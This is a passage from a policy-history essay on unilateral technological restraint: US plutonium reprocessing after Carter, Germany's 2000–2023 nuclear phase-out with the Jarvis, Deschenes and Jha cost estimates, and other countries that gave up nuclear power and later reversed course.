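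Reagan's change mattered more abroad. Instead of approving Japan's requests to reprocess American fuel one at a time, the United States gave consent in advance under an agreement that took effect in 1988. President Clinton stated in 1993 that the United States did not encourage civil use of plutonium and did not itself reprocess, but would respect its commitments to Western Europe and Japan. President George W. Bush revived interest in reprocessing in 2006 with a programme to develop types less useful to bomb makers, but it led to no commercial plant.

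### What happened to the plutonium

Other countries expanded reprocessing after 1977 roughly as they had planned, but more slowly. When Japan's Tokai plant opened, the plants in France, West Germany and Japan that could take fuel from ordinary light-water reactors had a combined design capacity of about 650 tonnes a year. France's La Hague plant alone now has a licence for 1,700 tonnes a year, though it usually processes closer to 1,000. The world's stock of separated civil plutonium rose from a few tens of tonnes in the late 1970s to about 200 tonnes in 2000 and about 300 today. Britain holds about 140 tonnes of this and France about 100.

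Carter's advisers had foreseen a plutonium surplus. Oplinger warned in 1980 that it would reach several hundred tons by 2000. The Policy Review Committee expected an excess of over 350 tonnes in Europe and Japan if every project ran on time, and little or none if plants kept breaking down as they had in the past. The actual surplus fell between these two forecasts because the reprocessing plants ran late, but the breeder reactors meant to use the plutonium hardly ran at all. Japan's Monju breeder operated for 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. In 2017, the National Security Archive reported that Japan owned 48 tonnes of plutonium with no clearly defined use. Japan still owned about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, most of it stored in Britain and France.

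Several countries have since stopped.

| Country | What it stopped | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Dropped its planned large plant at Wackersdorf in 1989; united Germany ended shipments abroad in 2005 | Local protest, cheaper service in France, then the wider turn against nuclear power |
| Belgium | Let its contracts with France lapse in the 1990s | Cost and parliamentary opposition |
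| Britain | Closed its plant for light-water fuel in 2018 and its older one in 2022 | Foreign customers did not renew, and storage was cheaper |
| Japan | Retired Tokai in the 2010s | Cost of meeting new safety rules; a larger plant at Rokkasho is to replace it |

None of these decisions came within a decade of Carter's, and none of the governments gave American restraint as its reason. Britain went further in January 2025 and decided to turn its plutonium into a form suitable for burial instead of trying to use it. Rokkasho was designed to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. It was still unfinished in August 2024, when its owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027.

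Few countries followed the United States, but its restraint does not seem to have led others to reprocess more. The European and Japanese plans were older than Carter's announcement, and they shrank afterwards. The restraint could have made recycling more attractive elsewhere by raising the price of uranium, since American utilities that could not recycle plutonium had to buy more fresh fuel, but uranium became plentiful as reactor orders collapsed. The outcome is close to the constant-damage case in the last section's worked example, where a rival carries on at its old level. The direct effect of the restraint could have been large. Barnwell would have separated 300 tonnes of plutonium in twenty years at full capacity, as much as the whole civil stock today. That is an upper limit, since no comparable plant has run so smoothly, reactors would have burned some of the plutonium, and Barnwell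 might have failed even without Carter's decision.

### The quarrel over Carter's decision

Rossin makes three separate complaints. He argues that setting an example made no sense because other nations were never going to accept it, that the economic case against reprocessing was weaker than Carter's advisers believed, and that the policy lost the United States its technological lead and its credibility with allies.

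He is largely right about the example. More surprisingly, he says that most computer studies of the time showed fuel with recycled plutonium breaking even or doing slightly better than fresh uranium. But fuel made up only a quarter of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a small difference either way hardly mattered, and utilities cared more about disposing of waste and keeping the breeder option open. Carter's advisers also saw little to gain from reprocessing, and reasoned that even a modest risk of proliferation was therefore enough to rule it out. Their models showed that a delay of ten, twenty or thirty years would do little harm to the economy.

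Later events have favoured the advisers. Tom Clements, who directs a group that monitors the nuclear site next to Barnwell, wrote after Carter's death, in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024), that the financial and technical obstacles to commercial plutonium remain insurmountable. Reagan lifted the ban, and companies have been free to apply for a licence since, so Clements overstates his case when he says that an American prohibition has held. But this strengthens the economic argument, because no American company has built a commercial reprocessing plant in the more than forty years that the law has allowed it. The main counterexample is France, which routinely reprocesses spent fuel and recycles much of the plutonium in its reactors. A state-owned company does the work, and national policy supports it.

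This vindication doesn't support the idea of leading by example, however. If reprocessing was a poor investment, the United States gave up little by deferring it, and the countries that later stopped did so because they had found this out at their own expense. They might have saved money by learning from America in 1977, but they did not, even though the American case was available to them throughout more than two years of technical meetings.

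Rossin's account of lost influence conflates American restraint at home with attempts at leverage abroad. In a 1980 paper, the Policy Review Committee recorded in detail that allies resented the veto over fuel they had already bought, the yearly threat to cut off Euratom, and being treated worse than their neighbours. It recorded no complaints that the Barnwell plant was idle. The United States seems to have lost goodwill through its attempts at leverage, while its restraint at home mainly lost it an industry that was already in difficulty.

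### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government is now trying to bring reprocessing back. The Biden administration had paid for research on it. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that asked the Department of Energy to recommend a national policy on used fuel, including its reprocessing and recycling. The order also halted most of a programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium, and told the department to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel instead. In September 2025 Oklo, a reactor developer, announced plans for a fuel recycling centre in Tennessee, where the Clinch River breeder was to have been built. In January 2026 the department invited states to host sites for the whole fuel cycle, possibly including reprocessing. These are still only plans and invitations, and it is unclear, as it was for Allied in 1981, whether reprocessing would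 find customers.

American policy toward South Korea has changed too. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the White House said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, within the two countries' existing agreement and American law. The South Korean government had been asking for consent to reprocess for years. As long as Washington refused, South Korea did not reprocess, even after Reagan's reversal and during the decades when Japan went ahead.

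## Germany closes its reactors, 2000 to 2023

Germany closed seventeen working reactors that supplied about a quarter of its electricity, whereas the United States had barely any plutonium industry to give up. Germany also shared a grid with countries that could sell it replacement power within the hour. Economists can therefore estimate quite precisely how other producers responded to the closures, which nobody could do for plutonium.

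### From the 2000 agreement to the last closures

*The history of the Energiewende*, Clean Energy Wire's account of Germany's turn towards renewable energy, begins with wine growers who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, in the 1970s. The utility eventually backed down. Activists from this and other movements founded the Green party in 1980. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over parts of Germany and turned both the Social Democrats and a majority of Germans against nuclear power. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens.

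In June 2000 that government reached an agreement with the utilities that owned the reactors. Each reactor received a final quota of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and owners could transfer quota from older plants to newer ones. The agreement set no closing dates, but the last reactor was likely to use up its quota in about 2022. A 2002 law made the quotas binding and banned new plants. According to Clean Energy Wire, many activists saw the long transition as a betrayal, partly because a conservative government might reopen the deal.

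In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which would have kept the newest running into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for more than half a century, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by the end of 2022. Eight reactors closed immediately, and the law gave each of the other nine a closing date.

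The last three reactors ran a few months longer than planned because Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022 and Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted the reactors for the winter. They shut down on 15 April 2023. By then the government had agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion for investments and unused quotas that the 2011 law had made worthless.

### A domestic settlement

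German leaders presented the phase-out mainly as a way to end a quarrel at home. In the 2000 agreement, the utilities said they still disagreed with the government about nuclear power but would "respect the decision of the federal government" to end it in an orderly way. After Fukushima, the report of Merkel's ethics commission recommended closure to remove the risks from reactors in Germany. Neither document made the policy depend on what other countries did, although France had 58 reactors, some close to the German border.

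In June 2011 Merkel told the Bundestag that Fukushima had shown that the risks of nuclear power could not be safely controlled even in "a high-technology country like Japan". Her argument applied to every rich country with reactors, but she did not ask the others to close theirs, and in Europe she pressed for common safety tests. When she talked about setting an example, she meant in what would replace nuclear power. Announcing the closures in May, she said that Germany could be a "trailblazer" for a new age of renewable energy.

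Later governments did try to discourage nuclear power abroad. In 2022, for instance, Germany objected unsuccessfully to an EU plan to label some nuclear investments as sustainable. In Liefferink and Wurzel's terms, Germany was mostly a pioneer on closing reactors, acting whether or not anyone followed, and tried to be a leader on renewables.

Fukushima explains only part of Germany's phase-out, because the 2002 law already required one. The accident led Merkel to reverse her position, but she returned to a policy that was nine years old, and her 2011 timetable ended at about the same time as the original one.

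### What replaces a closed reactor

Supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment. In Europe, producers offer electricity for each hour at roughly what it costs them to run, and buyers take the cheapest offers first. Wind and solar come first because they cost almost nothing to run. Nuclear comes next, usually followed by lignite (a soft brown coal), hard coal and gas, though the order of the last three changes with fuel and carbon prices. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone.

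When a reactor closes, the next plants in this queue replace its output, so the replacement varies from hour to hour. For example, a simplified country might have 20 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear plants, 18 of lignite, 25 of hard coal and 20 of gas, and close 8 GW of its reactors.

| Hour | Demand | Wind and solar | Needed from other plants | Last plants running before the closure | What fills the 8 GW gap |
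|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy afternoon | 60 GW | 35 GW | 25 GW | Lignite | Lignite |
| Calm afternoon | 60 GW | 15 GW | 45 GW | Hard coal | Hard coal |
| Calm winter evening | 80 GW | 5 GW | 75 GW | Gas | Gas |

Foreign plants belong to the same queue. If a Czech coal plant has spare capacity and costs less to run than the next German one, its power flows into Germany until prices on the two sides meet or the lines between them are full. Germany may also export less, which has the same effect on its neighbours. Most French electricity is nuclear, but the extra power France sends often comes from other plants, because reactors are cheap to run and usually already produce nearly all they can. A French reactor can help if it was running below full power.

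Existing wind turbines and solar panels can't fill much of the gap left by a closed reactor, because they already produce whatever the weather allows, though a closure can let turbines produce slightly more where overloaded lines had forced them to stop. Renewables replace a reactor only if its closure leads someone to build more of them. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A large reactor produces about 10 TWh a year.

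A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore misleading. Renewable output grew by more than nuclear output fell, and coal output stayed roughly level from 2010 to 2017, so wind and solar power appear to have replaced the reactors. But if most of the turbines and panels would have been built anyway, they could have replaced coal had the reactors kept running.

### The study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha

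Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They collected hourly data for 2010 to 2017 on demand, weather, fuel and carbon prices, trade across each border and the output of each type of plant. For 2015 to 2017 they also had the hourly output of each large plant. They used these data to predict how much electricity each plant would generate under given conditions. They made the predictions with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees.

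They then compared two runs of the model, one with the closures and one with the lost nuclear output put back. The model is more accurate over long periods than in any single hour. A later version in Jarvis's thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), explained about 96 percent of the variation in plants' average yearly output when tested on data that had not been used to fit it.

According to the working paper, the closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal added 28.5 TWh, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite made up most of the rest. Wholesale prices rose by 3.9 percent, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent.

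The extra coal smoke did the most harm. Jarvis and colleagues took the reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot from each plant and combined them with existing estimates of the damage these do to health. This gave about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued each at $7.9 million, a figure based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. The yearly costs came to:

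| Item | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of running power plants and importing | 1.6 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| **Total (from unrounded figures)** | **12.2** |

The saving from lower accident risk looks small for a policy meant to prevent an accident, so Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay for themselves. At $12 billion a year, keeping reactors closed from 2011 to 2032 would cost about $250 billion. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even only if Germany otherwise faced a one in three chance of an accident on that scale in those 21 years. They cite an estimated 50 percent chance of such an accident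 somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its proportional share of that risk is a chance of less than 1 percent over 21 years.

In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the closures. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of a visible disaster and underestimate the deaths from coal smoke, because nobody can trace a particular death to a particular chimney.

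### Why the published cost is lower

The figures people still quote, 1,100 deaths and $12 billion, come from the working paper. The published article, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (*Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Jarvis's thesis falls between the two versions and shows how the estimate changed.

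| | Working paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2010–2017 | 2010–2019 |
| Change in nuclear output, TWh a year | −53.2 | −56.4 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | +17.1 |
| Gas | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Net imports | +10.2 | +14.0 |
| Wind and solar built because of the closures | None in the main case | +15.0 |
| Cost a year | About $12 billion | About €3 billion (range 1.4 to 8.7) |

The thesis covers two more years, and in its main case the phase-out leads to extra wind and solar power that grows to 30 TWh a year by 2020. It also counts larger savings from closing reactors. The working paper put the cost of running a reactor at about $10 per megawatt-hour. The thesis uses about €30 per megawatt-hour for all the continuing costs of an old plant, plus roughly €500 million per reactor for the work needed to extend its life.

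These changes cannot explain the whole drop. The working paper had already tested the effect of 30 TWh of extra renewables, which lowered its total only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Its figure for deaths alone was far above the thesis's €3 billion total, so most of the difference must come from a lower estimate or valuation of the damage to health. The working paper's figure for that damage depended heavily on its assumptions and data. Its total fell to $6.4 billion when it used an OECD estimate of $3 million per life. The damage from early deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion, when it estimated deaths using readings from air-quality monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions.

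Other researchers' estimates of the death toll differ by more than this. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint based on hourly generation data, attributes about 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the closures since 2011. Over twelve years, that averages fewer than 500 deaths and about 19 million tonnes a year, roughly half the working paper's rates. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths. It values the extra carbon dioxide at €74 billion, or €78 a tonne, which implies about 950 million tonnes, four times the preprint's total.

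A supporter of the phase-out can argue that even the lower estimates are too high, because they credit the policy with too little of the growth in renewables. Rogge and Johnstone, in *Exploring the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions*, report a 2014 telephone survey of 390 German companies that made equipment for renewable power. The managers regarded the nuclear phase-out as by far the most influential policy for the further growth of renewables, and the companies' spending on innovation was consistent with this view. The managers had reason to praise a policy that removed a competitor, but they also knew why they were investing. Jarvis's thesis shows that if the closures led to 60 TWh of extra renewables by 2020 instead of 30, they reduced the output of coal plants in the later years.

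Deschenes, in *Out of phase*, replies that coal and net imports remained the main replacements even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The thesis's results support this for coal, but in its main case wind and solar added slightly more than imports. A stronger reply is that the closures cost more than they saved even on the low estimate. At €3 billion a year, the chance of an accident like Fukushima over 21 years would have to be a little under one in ten to justify them, rather than one in three. That is still about ten times the chance that worldwide accident estimates suggest for Germany. The conclusion would change if renewables would have grown much more slowly without the phase-out. No model can settle that, because it depends on how German politics would have developed with the reactors still open.

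### Electricity trade and who gained

The trade figures give a rough estimate of leakage. If the activity Germany gave up is producing nuclear electricity, leakage is the share of the lost output that foreign reactors made up. Net imports rose by 14 TWh a year according to the thesis, compared with 56.4 TWh of lost nuclear output. Even if all the extra imports had come from reactors, leakage would have been only about 25 percent. The true figure must be lower, because much of the change in trade was at the Danish and Czech borders as well as the French one. Denmark has no reactors, and the Czech Republic has many coal plants.

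For most of this period, higher "net imports" meant that Germany was exporting less. The thesis estimates that after 2011 Germany sold an average of 18 TWh a year more than it bought, and that this surplus would have been 32 TWh if its reactors had stayed open.

Owners of German coal plants gained the most. In the working paper, higher prices and more hours of operation raised the yearly operating profits of lignite plants by 17 percent and those of hard-coal plants by 64 percent. The owners exploited the phase-out in the neutral sense that they profited from it. They included the four utilities that lost the reactors, which may have softened those utilities' opposition. Foreign power companies also gained, but none had to build anything or change its plans, because the spare plants already existed and were brought into use through an hourly auction.

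Germany became a net importer of electricity only in 2023, when it bought about 10 TWh more than it sold. Net imports rose to between 25 and 30 TWh in 2024, roughly 5 percent of consumption, and were somewhat lower in 2025. France and Denmark were the largest net suppliers in 2024. The last reactor closures can explain only part of this change, although critics of the phase-out often blame them for the imports. The three reactors had produced little more than 30 TWh in 2022, and Germany's trade balance moved by around 50 TWh between 2022 and 2024. French reactors had recovered from a year of repairs, and carbon prices had made German coal plants expensive to run, so imports were replacing coal as well as nuclear power.

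German coal plants generated about 260 TWh in 2010 and little more than 100 in 2024, with no rebound after 2023, while renewables grew to supply more than half of the country's electricity. This is consistent with Jarvis and colleagues, who argue that coal would have fallen sooner if the reactors had kept running. But because coal generation has fallen so far, the yearly death toll from the 2010s can't be assumed to hold today.

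### How the EU's emissions cap changes the result

European power plants need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can trade them. If the limit is firm, a German coal plant that runs more to replace a reactor must buy allowances that someone else would have used. The price rises until a steelworks in Spain or a power plant in Poland emits less, and Europe's total stays the same. Closing a reactor then makes emissions cuts more expensive for everyone but adds no carbon to the atmosphere. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

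The limit was looser than this in the 2010s. A recession and other policies left companies with a surplus of more than a billion allowances, which kept the price low. Surplus allowances mostly covered any extra German tonne, so nobody else had to cut much at the time. Under the original rules, companies would have used the saved allowances later, so the extra tonne would only have moved emissions from one decade to another.

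In 2019 the EU began to take allowances out of the market whenever the surplus was too large, and in 2023 it started cancelling most of those it had taken. This partly undid the waterbed effect. Suppose Germany's closures added one tonne of emissions and so made the surplus one tonne smaller. The EU withdraws 24 percent of the surplus each year, so it withdraws 0.24 tonnes less in the first year. In the second year the reduction is 24 percent of the remaining 0.76 tonnes, and so on. Over five years the EU withdraws about 0.75 tonnes less (1 − 0.76⁵). If it would have cancelled all of those allowances, the extra German tonne has raised total emissions by about three quarters of a tonne.

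The working paper counted every extra tonne from Germany as an addition to the world's total. Treating the cap as perfectly firm would remove the $1.8 billion of climate damage from its estimate and leave about $10 billion. The cap does not protect Germans from coal smoke, because deaths depend on where the smoke is. It may, however, reduce coal burning in other countries and save lives there. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a summary by the Toulouse School of Economics, points out that the study counts only people living in Germany. The study therefore omits both any lives saved abroad and the people across the border harmed by German smoke.

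### Solar panels, the part that spread

Under a firm emissions cap, closing a reactor uses up allowances and installing a solar panel in Bavaria frees them for someone else to use, so neither changes total emissions. Germany's support for solar power had its main effect outside Europe, by lowering the price that other countries paid for panels.

The coalition that negotiated the nuclear phase-out also passed the Renewable Energy Act in 2000. Anyone who put solar panels on a roof or field could sell the electricity to the grid for about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price, guaranteed for 20 years. Grid companies had to buy the electricity and passed the cost on to consumers. Clean Energy Wire notes that the act went through parliament with virtually no opposition, unlike the phase-out.

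From 2004 to 2010 Germany installed between about 30 and 60 percent of the world's new solar panels each year. With a guaranteed market, manufacturers built bigger factories, many in China, where companies bought German machinery to make panels that they sold to Germany. The cost of panels has tended to fall by about 20 percent each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. Capacity doubled about five times between 2000 and 2010, from a little over 1 GW to about 40 GW, which at that rate would reduce the cost to about a third. By 2024 it had doubled more than five times again, and panels cost over 95 percent less than in 2000.

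Countries that had never been interested in Germany's example bought solar panels. In 2024 China installed more than twice as much solar capacity as Germany had ever built. China had also copied Germany's guaranteed price for solar electricity, introducing a national one in 2011, and dozens of other countries had copied it too. Most buyers today no longer need such a guarantee. Like the windy countries in Brandt's example, they benefit from what Germany paid to learn.

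Japan, Spain, Italy and California also helped lower the cost of solar panels by subsidising demand, and Chinese banks and local governments helped by financing the factories. But if Germany's subsidies were responsible for even 3 percent of the roughly 2,100 TWh that the world's solar panels produced in 2024, they added more electricity than the 56 TWh a year lost when Germany closed its reactors.

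Germany could have subsidised solar power and kept its nuclear plants, so the spread of cheap solar power should not be credited to the reactor closures. Panel prices had already collapsed by the time most of the reactors that survived 2011 closed. The two policies did come from the same political movement, which needed an alternative to both coal and uranium, and voters might not have paid for the subsidies without the promise of the closures. But other countries took up solar power rather than the nuclear phase-out. Cheap solar power weakens the case for new reactors, especially in sunny countries, yet China has been building more reactors than any other country while also installing the most panels.

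Germany paid heavily for going first. Subsidies for renewables of all kinds made up about a quarter of a household's electricity price in the late 2010s. Early solar panels cost far more than later ones, and their owners received high rates for two decades. German manufacturers lost the market that the subsidies had created. Q-Cells, for a time the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and Chinese companies now make more than 80 percent of the world's panels. Going first thus hurt Germany most in solar power, the one area where other countries followed it.

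### The German debate in 2026

High gas prices have reopened the argument over nuclear power. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said some EU countries had made a strategic mistake by deciding to abandon it. ERR's *Merz*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, says that Chancellor Friedrich Merz replied that he regretted the German exit but that it was irreversible. His Christian Democrats favour nuclear power, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, do not. Changing the law would require votes from the far-right AfD, which Merz has ruled out working with. The Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026) reports that the AfD proposed restarting nuclear power, also in March.

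Economy minister Katherina Reiche has gone further than Merz. Mediafax's *Ministra Economiei din Germania cere reevaluarea politicii nucleare* quotes her telling the Financial Times that the closures left her with gas as the only constant source of power. She wants Germany to take some part in Europe's nuclear revival. European gas prices had risen by more than 60 percent since the start of the war in Iran, and German electricity for delivery in May cost four times as much as French. That gap would overstate what the phase-out cost, though it makes a powerful political argument. The three reactors that closed in 2023 had a combined capacity of about 4 GW, and even with them running, gas plants would often have set the German price.

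Germany's ability to restart any of its reactors depends partly on engineering. World Nuclear News's *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports a letter to the government from former plant managers and other specialists, who called a restart "technically feasible and sensible". Rainer Klute, a nuclear expert quoted by ERR, says that repairing the partly dismantled plants would cost much less than building new ones. But every month of dismantling adds to the cost, and an operator would need to trust that the next government would not change the law again.

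New reactors have few backers among those who would have to pay for them. Markus Krebber, the head of RWE, Germany's largest power company and a former owner of reactors, says that no supplier in the world can guarantee a completion date and a fixed price for small reactors, so a private company cannot invest in them. Environment minister Carsten Schneider, a Social Democrat, argues that a technology that still needs state support after 75 years has failed. Calls for a change have still continued, and in late November Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that experts were demanding a new energy policy that includes nuclear power.

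## Other countries that gave up nuclear power, and those that changed their minds

In 1978, Austrians voted against opening their country's only nuclear power plant, more than two decades before Germany agreed to close its reactors. At least eight other governments have since given up nuclear power or announced that they would. Most of them have reversed the decision or begun to reconsider it.

| Country | Decision | Date and circumstances | Latest legal position |
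|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Refused to open its only plant, then banned nuclear power | November and December 1978; a close referendum | Ban in force, and in the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden | Phase-out by 2010, after finishing the planned reactors | March 1980; referendum a year after Three Mile Island | Phase-out repealed in 2010; limits on the number and location of reactors lifted since 2023 |
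| Spain | Stopped work on five reactors | 1984; new Socialist government, indebted utilities, attacks by Basque separatists | Cancellation final since 1994; a 2019 agreement closes the last seven reactors from 2027 to 2035, but the owners of two asked in 2025 for more time |
| Denmark | Left nuclear power out of its energy plans before building any | March 1985; long campaign, no recent accident | Parliament approved a study of nuclear power in May 2025 without lifting the ban |
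| Italy | Closed its four plants by 1990 | November 1987; referendum after Chernobyl, and a second in June 2011 after Fukushima | Government approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors |
| Belgium | 40-year limit on seven reactors, ban on new ones | January 2003; Greens in government | Repealed in May 2025 |
| Switzerland | No replacements for its five reactors | May 2011; ten weeks after Fukushima | Ban on new reactors since 2018; government proposed lifting it in August 2025 |
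| Taiwan | No nuclear power after 2025 | January 2017; new government, years of protest after Fukushima | Last reactor closed in May 2025, the month the legislature allowed closed reactors to apply to restart |
| South Korea | No new reactors or extensions | June 2017; new president, a strong earthquake in 2016 | Never a law; the next president dropped it in 2022 |

These countries gave up very different amounts of nuclear power. Denmark had no power reactors, while Belgium promised to close reactors that supplied about half its electricity. South Korea's policy was only a presidential programme, and within months the government let builders finish two reactors after a citizens' panel voted in favour of completing them.

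### Accidents, elections and foreign examples

Most of the nine decisions to give up nuclear power did not come soon after a major accident. Three came within two years of one: Sweden's after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (March 1979), Italy's after Chernobyl (April 1986) and Switzerland's after Fukushima (March 2011). Those two-year periods cover 6 of the 40 years from 1978 to 2017. On average, one country gave up nuclear power every two years during those periods and about every six years otherwise. The difference is large, but it rests on few cases. If the nine decisions had fallen at random over the 40 years, three or more would have landed in those periods about one time in seven.

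This count may understate the effect of accidents, since campaigners in Taiwan and South Korea were still citing Fukushima six years later. But most countries with reactors kept using nuclear power after each accident, so an accident alone cannot explain why these few stopped. Elections explain more, because in Spain, Belgium, Taiwan and South Korea, as in Germany in 1998, the decision came after a party that had promised to limit or end nuclear power entered government.

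Switzerland and Germany, which share a border and a language, both turned against nuclear power in the spring of 2011. Both governments seem to have been reacting to Fukushima, and the dates suggest that Switzerland did not copy Germany. The Swiss energy minister suspended applications for new reactors on 14 March, the same day that Merkel suspended her extension. On 25 May the Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors, five days before Merkel announced her coalition's plan. The policies also differed, since Germany set closing dates and Switzerland let its reactors run for as long as they were safe.

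Italy's second referendum on nuclear power was being organized before the Fukushima accident. Opponents of a government plan for new reactors collected signatures in 2010, and the constitutional court approved the vote in January 2011. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, reports that 94 percent of voters rejected the plan that June. The accident probably enlarged the majority and helped the vote reach the turnout it needed to be valid.

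Belgium is a more plausible follower of Germany, but it may have acted independently. Its law came nine months after the German one took effect, and the Belgians knew what the German government intended. However, the coalition that the Belgian Greens joined in July 1999 settled on a 40-year limit before the German utilities had agreed to anything, and Belgium didn't copy Germany's tradable quotas. Green parties in both countries had demanded a phase-out, and two such parties with similar programmes entering office within a year of each other would be enough to produce similar laws.

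Some politicians did cite foreign examples. When South Korea closed its oldest reactor in June 2017, President Moon Jae-in said that advanced Western countries were rapidly reducing nuclear power while Korea kept adding to it. He had already promised to reduce it during his election campaign, so he may have used the comparison mainly to reassure doubters. Foreign restraint can help a politician by making a contested policy look normal. But Moon's successor dropped the policy a year before Germany closed its last reactors.

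Protesters copied one another more readily than governments did. Swiss campaigners occupied the site of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst in April 1975, weeks after protesters occupied the site at Wyhl, about 70 kilometres away. That year a Danish student designed the smiling sun badge with the words "Nuclear power? No thanks", which appeared in dozens of languages.

Barsebäck, a Swedish plant about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen, is the clearest case of one country influencing another's reactors. Danish governments pressed Sweden for years to close it, and Sweden shut its two reactors in 1999 and 2005, before any others. Sweden had already decided on a phase-out, so the pressure probably had more effect on which plant closed first than on whether any closed. The Danes also wanted a danger to their capital removed, and they could have asked for that even if they had built reactors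 of their own.

### Why Austria's ban lasted

Austria began building its nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, in 1972. The reactor, with a capacity of about 700 megawatts, was ready to start by 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who wanted to open it, hoped a referendum would end the growing protests. On 5 November, 50.5 percent voted against opening it, a margin of about 30,000 in 3.2 million votes. Kreisky had hinted he might resign if he lost, and some conservatives probably voted against the reactor to get rid of him. He stayed in office, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power.

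Austria voted against nuclear power almost five months before Three Mile Island, when none of its neighbours had given it up, so the decision was not a response to a major accident or a neighbour's example. Austria would probably have operated a reactor if turnout had been slightly different or the chancellor had not tied his own future to the result.

The narrow result might easily have been overturned, but Austria could keep the ban with relatively little disruption. Rivers supplied about two thirds of its electricity, and there was only one nuclear plant, so few workers, towns or companies depended on nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power tried to lift the ban in the 1980s but could not get the two-thirds majority they needed in parliament, and in 1985 the plant's owners began to wind up the project. Chernobyl's fallout reached Austria the next year and ended the debate. One drawback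 of the ban was that utilities built a coal plant at nearby Dürnrohr, which used the power lines meant for Zwentendorf.

Austria's neighbours did not follow. Within seven years of the referendum, Switzerland, West Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Yugoslavia had all started new reactors. Austria later tried harder to change their minds. It objected to the Czech plant at Temelín, which opened anyway, but obtained extra safety commitments while the Czech Republic was negotiating to join the European Union. Austria also sued over the EU's sustainability label for nuclear investments, and lost in September 2025. It achieved the most when it could veto Czech membership, much as the United States had influence because it could withhold its fuel.

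### Belgium's reversal

Belgium had much more to lose. Its 2003 law scheduled all closures for 2015 to 2025, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*. The coalition that passed the law therefore left every closure to later governments, which amended it in 2013 and 2015 to keep the oldest reactors running for ten more years.

Belgium closed two reactors on schedule in September 2022 and January 2023, during Europe's gas crisis. By then its energy minister, a Green, was leading the government's negotiations to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, open until 2035. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), the state took half ownership of the two reactors and assumed responsibility for nuclear waste. In return, the French owner, Engie, agreed to pay the state €15 billion.

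In May 2025 parliament repealed the 2003 law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. DW quotes the energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, welcoming the end of "two decades of blockages and hesitation". Bihet's liberal party had been in the coalition that passed the law. Belga News Agency's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* reports that the Greens voted against the repeal, while the French-speaking Socialists, also members of the old coalition, abstained. The phase-out had lasted while its costs were in the future, but by the time the reactors were due to close, gas was expensive and only the Greens would still vote for it.

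Two of the remaining reactors still closed after the repeal, Tihange 1 that September and Doel 2 in December. Both were about 50 years old, and Engie no longer wanted to extend their lives. In April 2026 the government began negotiating to buy the whole fleet, including the closed reactors, so that it could run some for longer and build new ones. The two sides missed deadlines in October and November because they disagreed about the price, and set another for 12 December.

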